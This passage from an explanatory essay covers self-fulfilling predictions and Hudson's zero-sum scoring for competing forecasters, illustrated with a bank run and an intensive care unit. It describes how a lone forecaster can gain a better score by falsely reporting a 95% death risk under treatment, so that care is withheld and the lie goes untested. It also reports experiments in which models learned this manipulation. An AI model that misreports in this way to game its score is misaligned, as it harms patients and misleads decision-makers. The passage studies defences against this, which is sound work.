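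This last case shows why the purpose of a search inside a predictor matters. A model that only simulates depositors uses the result as a fact about them. A model that compares its own possible forecasts by expected score would publish 95%, even without a goal of making the bank fail. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus* therefore argued that self-fulfilling prophecies show that developers have not correctly specified what they want, and are not really a problem of malign inner agents.

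One remedy is to commit in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model what would happen in that case. For the bank, the answer is 10% if depositors stay calm when they see no forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because other models might still publish forecasts that people act on.

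### Making forecasters compete

Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because the unit gives the extra care if the forecast is 90% and withholds it if the forecast is 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so the unit withholds the care and the risk stays at 90%. Hudson's solution is to ask more than one forecaster what would happen under each available decision.

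A single forecaster can still gain by misleading the hospital when asked for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Suppose the risk of death is 20% with the care and 90% without it. Death is easier to predict at 90%, so the forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.16 if it provides it. The forecaster can get the better score by falsely claiming that patients who receive the care have a 95% risk. The hospital then has no reason to provide it, so nobody finds out that the claim was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out this kind of manipulation by a single forecaster.

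Hudson's rule gives each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores add up to zero. If the hospital makes an outcome easier to predict, everyone's original score improves and the gains cancel out. GRPO's subtraction of the group average has the same effect when all attempts are scored on the same outcome. The hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it.

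Suppose one forecaster claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, and a second truthfully says 20%. The hospital believes the lower figure and gives the care. The false forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.72 and the true one 0.16, so the first forecaster does worse by 0.56. Exaggerating how well an option will turn out doesn't help either, because the hospital takes that option and the forecast is then scored against the result.

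Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters are scored by a zero-sum rule, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and gives these incentives must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but real forecasters don't.

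The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To encourage manipulation, Hudson let training adjust the forecasts for their effect on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster than removing the incentive for it.

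A regulator could ask several forecasters how likely the bank is to fail with and without a government guarantee of deposits. The regulator would have to keep the answers private until the decision, because depositors might also react to them. If the forecasters instead published a single probability, zero-sum scoring would remove the reward for making the failure predictable, but it wouldn't ensure that depositors stayed calm. Two forecasters who both announced 95% would get the same score as two who both announced 10%.
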